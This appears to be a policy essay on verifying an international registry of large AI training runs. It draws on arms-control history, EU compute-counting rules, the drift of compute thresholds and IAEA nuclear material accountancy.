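States could start the last three layers with little preparation. The first three are the most useful for catching a false declaration, but Baker and colleagues warn that a cheating state could probably get around them until researchers solve several problems, such as detecting code written to fool a rerun.

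Several layers of verification provide redundancy. Suppose three independent layers would each expose an undeclared run half the time. The chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so together they would catch it 87.5% of the time. This calculation fails if the layers share a weakness. Whistleblower programs and interviews both depend on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, so a small, carefully chosen team would weaken both. Adding a sensor to an interview program probably helps more than adding a second program that relies on the same employees.

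### What it would cost and who would run it

Baker and colleagues leave open which organization should do the checking. *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes a deal in which each country regulates its own companies and the other countries verify the results. The United States and China would start, and every country with a major AI program or part of the chip supply chain would eventually join. The plan is meant to slow AI development so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of within a few years.

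Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarize the plan's case for verification in notes to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project. About 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centers that states could declare. The first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and checking would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion site. If these estimates are roughly right, money is not the main obstacle to verification.

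The 99% figure is less reassuring for a registry than for a slowdown. For every 10 million H100-equivalents in the world, the other 1% is 100,000, enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP if one state could gather them. Kokotajlo argues that a secret project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. That would protect a slowdown, which aims to stop anyone from racing ahead, but a registry that requires notice of every run above a fixed size would still have missed one.

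Plan A also avoids much of the secrecy problem by having companies publish how they train their models and what happens in their research clusters, while keeping customers' conversations private. An inspector could then look at a training run without learning anything the public didn't know. But companies would lose their main advantage over competitors, which the hardware in the Oxford scheme is meant to protect.

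Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, which defends Plan A, says one of the most common objections was that tracking chips would create a "global panopticon". It argues that if both governments know where all the chips are, neither can cheat even if it wants to. This overstates what tracking does, because a government can still expel the inspectors and use the chips as it likes. Kokotajlo's team puts the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5% to 20%.

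Someone would also have to build the prototypes. IFP, an American think tank, wants CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, to lead a consortium with industry that would develop verification technology, offer places to test it and build a fully verifiable data center. The United States could do all of this before China agreed to anything. IFP also wants American intelligence agencies to develop their own ways of monitoring computing abroad.

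The best evidence on who should carry out the inspections is what states have accepted before. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) analyzes an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. States in two-party treaties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties among many states used inspectors from an international institution 47% of the time, about ten times the rate in two-party treaties. Those institutions also relied on remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often.

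For a treaty among many countries, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose creating a new organization instead of giving the IAEA more work. Its first layer would continuously collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely and others when the data looked odd or a member country asked. An unexplained anomaly could also trigger a surprise inspection automatically, so that no government would have to accuse a powerful rival.

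They foresee trouble finding staff, since international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They also expect AI to change so fast that inspectors would have to keep revising their procedures. Their study came out of a two-day research event, and its counts show what states agreed to, not whether the inspections worked. For an agreement between only the United States and China, the counts support direct inspection by each side. The draft by Scher and colleagues combines the two models, with inspectors from both countries and a technical body to coordinate them.

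### A registry without a limit

Most of these proposals would limit AI. Scher and colleagues propose a ban, and Plan A and AI Frontiers propose a slowdown, while Daley's agreement would provide only for notice. Baker and colleagues and the Oxford researchers design checks for whatever rules states choose. One rule Baker and colleagues consider would only require developers to disclose every frontier model and the FLOP used to train it.

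Scher and colleagues also describe one possible path to their ban, in six stages, the second of which is a notice system. Each year the United States and China would confidentially tell each other about their most consequential AI systems, including their purpose, their hardware and the location and capacity of data centers. They would also give notice before major training runs. The two countries would not test ways to verify chip use until the third stage, so at first each would rely mostly on the other's word and its own intelligence gathering.

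The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be better to begin with domestic regulation and expand it into an international agreement, a different order from the one in the group's earlier scenario. An American registry with working inspections would at least show China what it was being asked to accept.

A notice-only registry could omit much of the 2025 draft, including approved training methods, restrictions on research and permission for each run. With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, it could also ignore most small clusters. A thousand H100s, at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, would take about eight years to reach that threshold. Clusters of that size would matter only if a state combined many of them.

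Inspectors would have to discover an undeclared run before it ended, or the agreement would give states no warning. A site with 100,000 H100s takes 29 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so weekly visits might be enough. A site ten times as large takes about three days, so inspectors would have to stay on site or leave instruments that report continuously.

States have accepted the constant presence of inspectors before. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Watching the gate was enough because a missile has to leave by truck. Inspectors at a data center would need to know what was happening inside, because a trained model can leave on a storage device or stay in the building.

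## The case that verification cannot bear the weight

An inspector who sees enough of a data center to rule out an undeclared run will also see much that is unrelated to the agreement. Some scholars think this problem explains why rivals so rarely agree to limit their weapons. If they are right, better inspections could make a registry harder to negotiate.

### Seeing enough without seeing too much

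Two rivals in an arms race could often save money by agreeing on limits. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each expects the other to cheat in secret. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) find this explanation incomplete, because a state could prove its honesty by letting the other side's inspectors go anywhere. They ask why states refuse to do this.

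They argue that a deal has to meet two requirements. The monitoring state must be likely enough to catch cheating that the other state won't try it. But the monitoring must not reveal so many weaknesses that the monitoring state would rather exploit them, by attacking or by arming itself, than keep the deal. If deterring cheating requires more openness than the monitored state can safely allow, the two states cannot make a deal, even though both would be better off with one.

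They express the minimum as an inequality. If we leave out a small discount for future gains, a state won't cheat as long as:

S × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] ≥ λG − k

S is the benefit the state would lose if the deal collapsed. λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. G is what success would gain, and k is what the attempt costs. The cheater loses S whether the attempt is detected or succeeds, because in the model nobody can keep a finished weapon secret.

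In an invented example, S is 20, G is 100, k is 2 and λ is 10%. Cheating then has an expected gain of 8, and deterring it requires detecting one in three unfinished attempts. If the chance of quick success doubles to 20%, the expected gain rises to 18 and the required detection rate to about 88%. A state that could safely allow only enough monitoring to detect 60% could make a deal in the first case but not in the second. This is a problem for a registry because a very large data center can finish a run in days.

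Coe and Vaynman test their theory on rivalries that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They did not agree on limits for aircraft and land forces, which would have required inspectors. Britain opposed inspections partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and France might have stopped relying on British promises of protection if it had found out. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors in the 1990s for a similar reason, fearing that they would help the United States overthrow him.

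The 1987 missile treaty that sent inspectors to Votkinsk is their main example of success. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realized it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. It later proposed access to a single factory, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. American officials knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

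These cases are good evidence that the trade-off is real. They are less helpful for predicting whether it would block a new agreement, because nobody can measure the minimum and maximum in advance. Coe and Vaynman infer them from what officials wrote at the time. They expect the trade-off to be milder where civilian companies own the sites in a country with a free press, and more severe where the same buildings hold other state secrets. American data centers mostly fit the first description, except where they also serve the military.

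### Daley's three warnings

Daley builds on this argument, so his article is not independent support for it. He warns that evidence of compliance often contains secrets too. To check a run, a monitor may ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. The answers could also reveal how fast the monitored state can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings do national security work.

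He also warns that better monitoring can mean better spying, an idea he takes from *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021). Even reports that give only totals could, over months, reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of broken chips could show how reliable a country's computing is. The inspected state also has to consider what its rival might learn by analyzing the stored reports with the AI available five years later.

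Daley also warns that instruments can't determine how much verification is enough. Their error rates can be measured, but politicians decide which error rates to accept.

His central claim is that these problems make each other worse. A state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves its rival less certain that the state is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's capital use that uncertainty to demand stronger proof. Stronger proof requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of espionage, so a better sensor can reduce the chance of agreement.

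Coe and Vaynman found that a proposed freeze on nuclear missiles failed in 1964, and that the similar SALT I talks later succeeded because satellites let each side see more for itself. By contrast, the feedback loop that Daley describes depends on sensors that need the other state's cooperation, as do most of the instruments proposed for data centers.

### Three inspections or seven

Daley's example of a political judgment about uncertainty is the negotiation over a complete ban on nuclear tests. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that scientists from both sides concluded in 1958 that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. Seismometers sometimes could not distinguish a test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to some of the suspicious sites.

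For a time the United States asked for 20 inspections a year, enough to sample 20% of the unidentified events on Soviet territory. By the end of 1962 it had cut its request to eight to ten, and by early 1963 to seven. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered two or three. He believed an American negotiator had suggested that two to four would be enough, but Kennedy (1963) denied this in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*. Khrushchev answered that he thought inspections unnecessary and was offering them only to reach agreement. After ten private meetings in January, the Soviet side ended the talks, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on them. In August the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground.

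The choice between three and seven inspections a year depended on how much risk of being caught would deter a cheat, which seismology could not determine. The original quota implies about 100 unidentified events a year. If one of them was a secret test and inspectors picked sites at random, they would have found it 3% of the time with three visits and 7% of the time with seven. The real odds would have been better because inspectors would have picked the most suspicious sites.

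Daley says that procedures and treaty language were also in dispute, and Burr and Montford's documents suggest that the number of inspections was not the main obstacle. Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections or even five. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", and Britain had opposed inspections in the 1930s for the same reason. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing to stay ahead, so even perfect seismic detection would not have changed their minds.

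A later dispute is a closer parallel to the registry because it concerned a threshold. A treaty signed in 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and the US government later accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) explain in *The Politics of Verification* that seismic waves weaken more under the Nevada test site than under the Soviet ones, so a formula fitted to Nevada overestimated the size of Soviet tests. The same formula had already given an estimate of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska. When the best estimate of the correction was applied, the Soviet results were consistent with the limit. Van der Vink and Paine, who favored tighter limits on testing, conclude that opponents of a complete ban exaggerated the uncertainty to delay it.

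Analysts could make the same kind of mistake about a training run. To estimate its FLOP from the number of chips and the days they ran, an analyst has to assume what fraction of their peak speed the chips reached. If the analyst assumes 40% and the true figure is 25%, the estimate is 60% too high, and a compliant run just below the threshold looks like a violation.

### When secrecy is worth more than warning

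All of this assumes that both states want an agreement. A state that is behind would welcome one, but Daley concedes that a state confident of a lasting lead would not. The leader's rival could use notice of a run to speed up its own or to try to steal or sabotage the model. In return, the leader would receive notice of runs that it expects to beat anyway.

The inequality shows why more inspectors would not help. A registry spares states some surprises but not the expense of racing, so keeping the deal is worth less than under a limit, say 5 instead of 20. Cheating also gains a state less, because it could carry out the same run openly and lose only the secrecy. If secrecy is worth 40, the monitoring state still needs to detect one in three unfinished attempts. But if a secret run could secure a permanent lead worth 100, cheating has an expected gain of 8, which is more than the 5 the cheater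 would lose even if it were certain to be caught.

The debate therefore depends in large part on whether an AI lead can become permanent. Daley thinks warning is most plausible while neither side can be sure that it can. If rapid progress convinced one side that the next model would decide the race, that side would lose its reason to cooperate, perhaps just when the other most wanted warning.

Dodge and Hochberg think the United States should try to keep its lead by moving as fast as possible and denying technology to its adversaries. They argue that China wants AI arms control because it is behind, and that it intends to cheat. In their view, American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies didn't have to. They also cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which the other parties knew about and did not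 punish.

The difference between the American and Chinese legal systems is a serious problem for any registry that relies on national enforcement. History gives skeptics of verification less support. Coe and Vaynman report that Britain and France both thought the intrusive inspections in Germany under the Treaty of Versailles had worked, and that Britain began to worry when the inspectors left. Versailles is better evidence that governments may not act on what inspectors find than that inspections fail. Washington might also learn more from a registry than Beijing would, because China is the more closed society. During the Cold War, American officials favored inspections partly because the Soviet Union was more closed than the United States.

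### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

The evidence on both sides comes largely from nuclear weapons, and AI differs from them in ways that mostly favor the doubters.

Nuclear material has civilian uses, but a visit to a reactor reveals little about the rest of a country's economy or armed forces. Chips have mostly civilian uses, and one data center may serve hospitals, banks and an intelligence agency, so inspecting it could reveal more. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that inspectors looking for sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use, only have to find out whether it is present, whereas AI inspectors may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. A registry avoids some of this difficulty by counting computation instead of judging capabilities.

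Copying is a more serious difficulty. Inspectors who find diverted plutonium can lock it up, but a state can easily copy a finished model and hide the copies.

AI methods also change quickly. The inspection procedures of the Chemical Weapons Convention date from 1997 and still largely work, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months. Some models now gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer a question, without a new training run for the developer to declare. Inspectors would have to keep up with these changes, but they earn a fraction of what AI companies pay engineers. The organization that enforces the chemical weapons treaty also loses experienced people because it limits staff to seven years of service.

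AI is easier to inspect in at least one way, because a frontier run produces evidence before the model is finished.

### What would change each side's mind

Supporters reply that verification only has to make cheating slow and risky. Coe and Vaynman's theory supports them, since it doesn't require perfect monitoring. Some officials in the test-ban talks held a similar view. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's second secretary of state, would have settled for an "imperfect" system that discouraged cheating, while conservative senators wanted an ironclad one. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, thought that having no treaty was riskier than secret tests under one.

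The same comparison favors a registry more than a cap. A state that complies with a cap while its rival cheats gives up models it could have built, whereas a state that complies with a registry keeps building and loses only some secrecy. Hiding a run would also probably slow the rival down. This reply fails if the rival would still finish the hidden run before anyone noticed.

Daley wants the two countries to test verification before they negotiate. Cloud companies, chip makers, laboratories and independent scientists would measure what size of undeclared run a system can detect, how often and how quickly it does so, and what else a rival could learn by combining its reports with other data. The testers would agree in advance on what a cheat could do, disclose their funding, repeat each other's experiments and publish the uncertainty in their results. The closest precedent is a group of scientists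 who spent two decades developing the monitoring system for a complete nuclear test ban, a pace much too slow for AI. Researchers have measured and reduced the leakage of secrets in six small verification tasks, but Daley says this doesn't show that a whole system could withstand a hostile state.

Anyone persuaded by Coe and Vaynman would welcome a system that reliably catches an undeclared run early and reveals little enough for both governments to tolerate. If every system good enough to catch the run also exposed military work, supporters of a registry should accept that those who doubted verification were right about current technology.

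Dodge and Hochberg would probably not be persuaded by either result, because their argument is about China's intentions. They expect China to join an agreement only if it sees an advantage, so even its signature would not reassure them. Better evidence would be China continuing to admit inspectors to important sites when it could gain by refusing.

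## Which training runs the registry should cover

Before inspectors can look for an undeclared run, the two governments have to agree on what counts as a training run and how large one must be to need an entry. If the definition is loose, a state can leave out a run without breaking the agreement. The registry will miss important runs if the size threshold is too high and fill up with trivial ones if it is too low.

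### Adding up the FLOP

The EU needed rules for counting training compute because its AI Act uses a compute threshold. The rules are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not legally binding but guide the Commission's enforcement.

The European Commission (2025) lets developers estimate training compute in either of the usual ways. They can multiply the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the utilization (the share of peak speed reached) and the training time, or they can count six FLOP per weight for each training token. If the number of chips changes during training, developers calculate the compute for each period and add the results.

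Suppose a developer makes a model in three stages. First, an older model writes practice problems, which become synthetic data for the new one. Second, in pretraining, the new model learns to predict text. Third, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. All the chips are H100s, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

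| Stage | Chips | Days | Utilization | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 20,000 | 15 | 30% | 0.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Pretraining | 100,000 | 20 | 40% | 6.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Reinforcement learning | 40,000 | 30 | 25% | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Total | | | | 10.3 × 10²⁵ |

The total is just over 10²⁶ FLOP, and the work took 84 million chip-hours.

An outsider would have to guess the utilization. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, and how much depends on the software and the kind of work. For 84 million chip-hours, utilization of 25% to 40% gives a total of 7.6 × 10²⁵ to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the run could fall below or above a threshold of 10²⁶.

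Even the developer only has to give a good-faith estimate. The Commission accepts a margin of error of 30%, so this developer could report 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and stay within the rules. It would have to document its assumptions, which an inspector could at least question.

The operation count also depends on how the chips store numbers. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on the 16-bit numbers assumed here. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the format. Scher and colleagues would count the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so that a developer can't lower the total by switching formats. Either rule would work as long as both states use the same one.

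### Where a run begins and ends

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommended counting only pretraining, which would make the example a run of 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the time, later training usually added about 1% to the pretraining computation. Apart from a small robotics model, the largest addition they knew of was about 14%. Other companies also fine-tune the same model many times, and recounting after each round would be a nuisance.

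This advice is out of date because developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning, and leaving it out could hide a large part of the work. Heim and Koessler themselves reported that improvements after pretraining could add as much capability as using 5 to 20 times more training computation.

Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computation that optimizes a model's weights, including reinforcement learning. But they treat training after pretraining as a separate run, so the example would become two runs, one of 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and one of 2.6 × 10²⁵. Generating the synthetic data wouldn't count because it doesn't change any weights. Only the EU's method, which adds all three stages, puts this model above 10²⁶ FLOP.

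The EU's general rule is to count computation that contributed to the model's capabilities and to ignore computation that only taught the staff something.

| Computation | Does the EU count it? |
|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer threw away | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Training models whose weights the developer merged into this one | Yes |
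| Training a larger model whose output taught this one | No |
| Training a separate model to score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | No |
| Safety testing | No |

In an agreement between rivals, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could miss capable models made by distillation. Distillation trains one model on another's output, and it can pass on much of a large model's ability with a fraction of the computation. A developer could train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and distill it into a second one with 2 × 10²⁵, which would need no entry. That matters little if the first model has one, but that model may predate the registry or belong to a company abroad. Each entry should therefore name the models that the new one learned from, though the developer may not know how much computation those models took.

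If a developer averages the weights of two models that each took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the EU counts 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the merged model, although merging itself takes almost no computation. A registry that requires notice before a run begins would get no notice of such a model, because both runs are finished before the merge takes the total over the threshold. Requiring notice from half the threshold would help, because if two models together exceed the threshold, at least one of them must exceed half of it.

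The case for covering abandoned runs is clearer. The EU has little reason to count a run that never became a model, but a rival state does. The run still used chips, so omitting it would leave some of the site's chip use unaccounted for, which would look like concealment. If states could leave out failed runs, a state could also hide a successful run by claiming it had failed. Advance notice of each run mostly solves this, since nobody knows at the start which runs will fail.

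People also continue to train some models after release. Under the EU's rules, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the FLOP used to train the original. The Commission chose a relative limit because the same change takes more computation on a larger model. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of the EU's threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

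This gives odd results for a registry of large runs. A third of the estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4 is 1.7 × 10²⁶. A company that knew that figure could modify the model using more compute than most countries' entire training runs without becoming responsible for the result. A company that didn't know it would become responsible after using a fiftieth as much compute.

Scher and colleagues set a fixed limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of any model that predates the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had released the weights of many of them. Governments can't stop people from using those weights, but they can try to stop large modifications. A notice-only registry could use the same kind of rule, requiring an entry whenever a project adds more than a set amount of FLOP to an existing model, whoever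 made the original.

Small updates to a registered model should require less than a full entry. OpenAI's GPT-3 began as eight models that varied in size by three orders of magnitude, and by 2024 the name covered at least fifty. McKernon and colleagues would let developers group similar versions into a family, much as the US Food and Drug Administration lets a manufacturer register several strengths of a drug together. After two years, a developer would have to start a new family. They would also require a full entry after a 20% increase, which should be measured from the last full entry. Otherwise, four increases of 19% would double the model's size without requiring another full entry.

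### How long a threshold lasts

Heim and Koessler accept that training computation is a crude guide to risk. More computation usually lowers a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Lower loss usually goes with greater ability, and greater ability with greater risk, but all three relationships are loose.

Supporters of the threshold defend it as an easy first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. Officials would then test what a model can do to decide which safeguards it needs. A developer can estimate the FLOP before training starts, and a cloud company can confirm the computing used without seeing code or data. The threshold also excludes small companies, since 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $70 million at 2024 prices. American environmental regulators similarly check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before they do a full risk assessment.

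This is a good argument for a registry, which requires only notice. If the filter includes a harmless model, the result is only some extra paperwork. The bigger problem is that the filter misses some models, and it will miss more as training methods improve.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A tenfold fall would take about two years at the low end of that range and about seven months at the high end.

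Heim and Koessler expected the link between computation and risk to weaken gradually. They may be right at the slow rate, but at the fast rate a threshold could be badly out of date within a year.

How much the growth of training runs matters for a fixed threshold depends on what the registry is for. Daley's agreement is meant to warn each side about what the other is building. If frontier runs keep growing fivefold a year, a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP will still cover them, along with a growing number of smaller runs. Heim and Koessler mention this as a reason to raise a threshold, because more and more small companies come under it.

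If one state finds a method that cuts the computation it needs tenfold, it could match a rival's model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations by using only 5 × 10²⁵. It would not have to register that run, so the rival would get no warning of the model most likely to surprise it. Registering too many runs seems a smaller problem than missing one like this.

Nobody has a convincing way to choose the starting threshold either. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international verification, four of which set no threshold. Of the other four, one would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, one above 10²⁵, and two above 10²⁷, a thousandfold range.

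### Falling thresholds, capability tests and chip-hours

The simplest remedy is to lower the threshold on a schedule. The table starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and shows how many H100s, at 40% utilization, are needed to complete a run of the threshold size in 90 days. The starting threshold requires about 32,000.

| Yearly fall | Threshold after one year | Chips needed | Threshold after three years | Chips needed |
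|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 |
| 10-fold | 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 10²³ | 32 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 540 | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | Less than 1 |

At the slowest rate, a schedule would keep the registry workable for several years. At the middle rate, inspectors would be looking for server racks by the third year, and at the fastest, one chip could finish a run that had to be declared in two weeks.

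The schedule would also have to rely on guesses about future methods, because much of the research behind them uses too little compute to be noticed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study by Barnett, which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the innovations used in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. But some of the most important ideas work differently at large scale, so developers have to test them in bigger runs, which a registry is more likely to cover.

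A schedule has the political advantage that the states argue about it only once. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could change the threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. The EU must adjust its threshold when technology requires, but the law contains no formula for doing so. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a recommendation to raise the EU threshold tenfold, to 10²⁶.

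Another remedy is a capability trigger, which would require an entry for any model with certain abilities, however little computation its training took. EU law already has one. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it lacks such capabilities. McKernon and colleagues suggest a trigger such as a score of 80% on a test of whether a model can copy itself and keep running without human help, though in 2024 they thought no reliable tests of this kind existed.

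A capability trigger comes too late to give warning. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they settled on FLOP because nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do. A rival would also have to trust the other government's testers or send its own to examine the model. As Barnett notes, some models become more capable when they compute for longer, so the test result depends on how much computing the testers allow.

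Tests would be more useful for correcting the threshold. If a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP performs as well as the registered ones, the threshold is too high. Scher and colleagues would use their middle range, 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, partly in this way, to see how quickly methods were improving.

The states could also register chips instead of runs. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors can keep tracking new chips and monitoring known ones as the threshold falls, because they follow each chip whatever the size of the run. Hidden sites become harder to find, though, since small ones look like ordinary buildings.

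A chip list alone wouldn't tell a rival what the other side was building, but chip-hours could replace FLOP as the trigger for registration. Developers would register any project that used more than 70 million H100-equivalent chip-hours, roughly what 10²⁶ FLOP takes at 40% utilization. The model in the example took 84 million, so it would need an entry, which inspectors could establish without knowing the utilization. A very efficient developer might get twice as many FLOP from the same hours, but that error is small compared with the threshold's drift of at least threefold a year.

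A trigger based on chip-hours would also have to fall over time, because better methods get more out of each chip-hour. Large services that answer customers' questions would pass it too, so developers would have to declare them as something other than training and let someone check. Still, chip-hours seem the best basis for a registry because they remove most of the arguments about where a run begins and ends. As the trigger falls, the registry would also become an account of how every large site uses its chips.

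### A specimen entry

Ansari found in April 2026 that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on developers' own figures for training computation and had no independent technical means of checking them. The entry below describes the three-stage model and adds one abandoned run. It shows the best available kind of check for each field, assuming inspectors have access to the site and the developer's records.

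| Field | Specimen entry | Checkable by | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site and chips | One site, 100,000 H100s, with serial numbers | Count | Covers only this site |
| Dates of each stage | 15, 20 and 30 days | Measurement | Power use shows that chips were busy, not what they were doing |
| Chip-hours | 84 million | Measurement | The owner may control the records |
| Utilization | 30%, 40% and 25% | Measurement | No meter that a rival could trust |
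| Total FLOP | 1.03 × 10²⁶ | Measurement | Any error in utilization carries over |
| Active weights | 10¹² | Count | Requires access to the model |
| Pretraining data | 1.15 × 10¹³ tokens | Recomputation | Requires the data and saved copies of the unfinished model |
| Work done in each stage | Synthetic data, pretraining, reinforcement learning | Recomputation | Requires the code and detailed logs |
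| Models it learned from | One older model by the same developer | Recomputation | Requires access to the older model |
| Abandoned runs | One, 6 million chip-hours | Measurement | Cannot confirm why it ended |
| Estimate filed before the start | 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Not at all when filed | Describes a plan |
| Purpose | General-purpose assistant | Not at all | The developer can change it later |
| Other computation that went into the model | None | Not at all | It could have happened anywhere |

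Of the registry's fields, utilization would improve most with better hardware. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough. Cloud companies' billing records already show chip-hours, but only for rented chips.

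No instrument at the declared site could confirm the last field. An inspector can at most compare it with the chip list. If every listed chip's hours have a confirmed explanation, any extra computation must have come from unlisted chips.

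## How nuclear accountancy detects diversion

Accounting for all the computing done on a list of chips is similar to the accounting the IAEA has done for nuclear material for more than fifty years. The IAEA relies on instruments, trained inspectors and a legal right of entry. Its record is the best available guide to how small a diversion such accounting can detect, and how quickly.

The rules are in the IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, a model agreement that the agency's board approved in 1971. Countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons sign agreements based on it that let the agency check all the material in their peaceful nuclear activities. The United States and China have no such obligation because the treaty recognizes them as nuclear powers. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the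 agency's conclusions for the five recognized powers covered only selected facilities.

Accountancy is the main tool under the IAEA agreement. Seals and cameras complement it, and the risk of early detection should deter states from diverting material.

### Dividing a plant into accounts

Each state divides its nuclear sites into material balance areas, such as a reactor or one part of a factory, where the operator can measure everything that enters and leaves and take stock of what is inside. The measurements happen at key measurement points, such as the tank where material arrives, the store for finished products and the outlet for waste.

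If one step in a factory involves commercial secrets, the state can ask for a special balance area around it, so that inspectors check what goes in and out without watching the process. A state can also keep its most sensitive design documents in its own country and let inspectors read them there. These rules ease the conflict between openness and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe, as long as measurements at the boundary are enough to detect diversion.

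The state files three kinds of accounting report:

1. The initial report lists all the nuclear material that the agreement covers. It is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect.
2. Inventory change reports record what entered or left each balance area, batch by batch. They are due within 30 days of the end of the month.
3. Material balance reports follow each physical inventory, when the operator measures everything on hand. They give the opening stock, the changes, the closing stock and the difference, with a list of every batch, and are due within 30 days.

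Operators must keep the records behind these reports for at least five years. If a state suspects an unusual loss, it must tell the agency without delay.

Inspectors compare the reports with the plant's own records, check that its instruments are calibrated, and collect duplicate samples for analysis. The agency also matches each plant's shipments with the receipts at their destination. It sometimes inspects several plants at once, so a state can't show the same material to inspectors twice. The agreement caps routine inspections by a formula based on how much material a plant handles. For a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, the limit is about 2,700 inspector-days, or roughly nine people working full time.

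Even nine people can't measure every container, so they take a random sample. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* gives the formula for its size:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here n is the number of containers to measure and N is the number in the store. β is the agency's accepted chance of missing a diversion. D is the number of containers someone would have to empty to get enough material for a bomb.

Suppose a store has 200 cans, each with 2 kg of plutonium, and the agency wants to detect the loss of 8 kg. A diverter could take that much by emptying four cans. Inspectors would then have to measure 88 cans for a 90% chance of finding at least one of the empty ones, or 32 for a 50% chance. If the diverter instead took a tenth of the plutonium from each of 40 cans, a sample of 12 would include one of those cans 90% of the time, but the inspectors would need an instrument precise enough to detect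 a loss of a tenth. They therefore usually combine quick checks of many containers with precise measurements of a few.

Sampling can detect false records because the cans hold less material than recorded. A diverter could also keep accurate records of what remains and hope that everyone attributes the shortfall to measurement error. Every can would then match its label, and only the material balance for the whole area could reveal the loss.

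### How much and how soon

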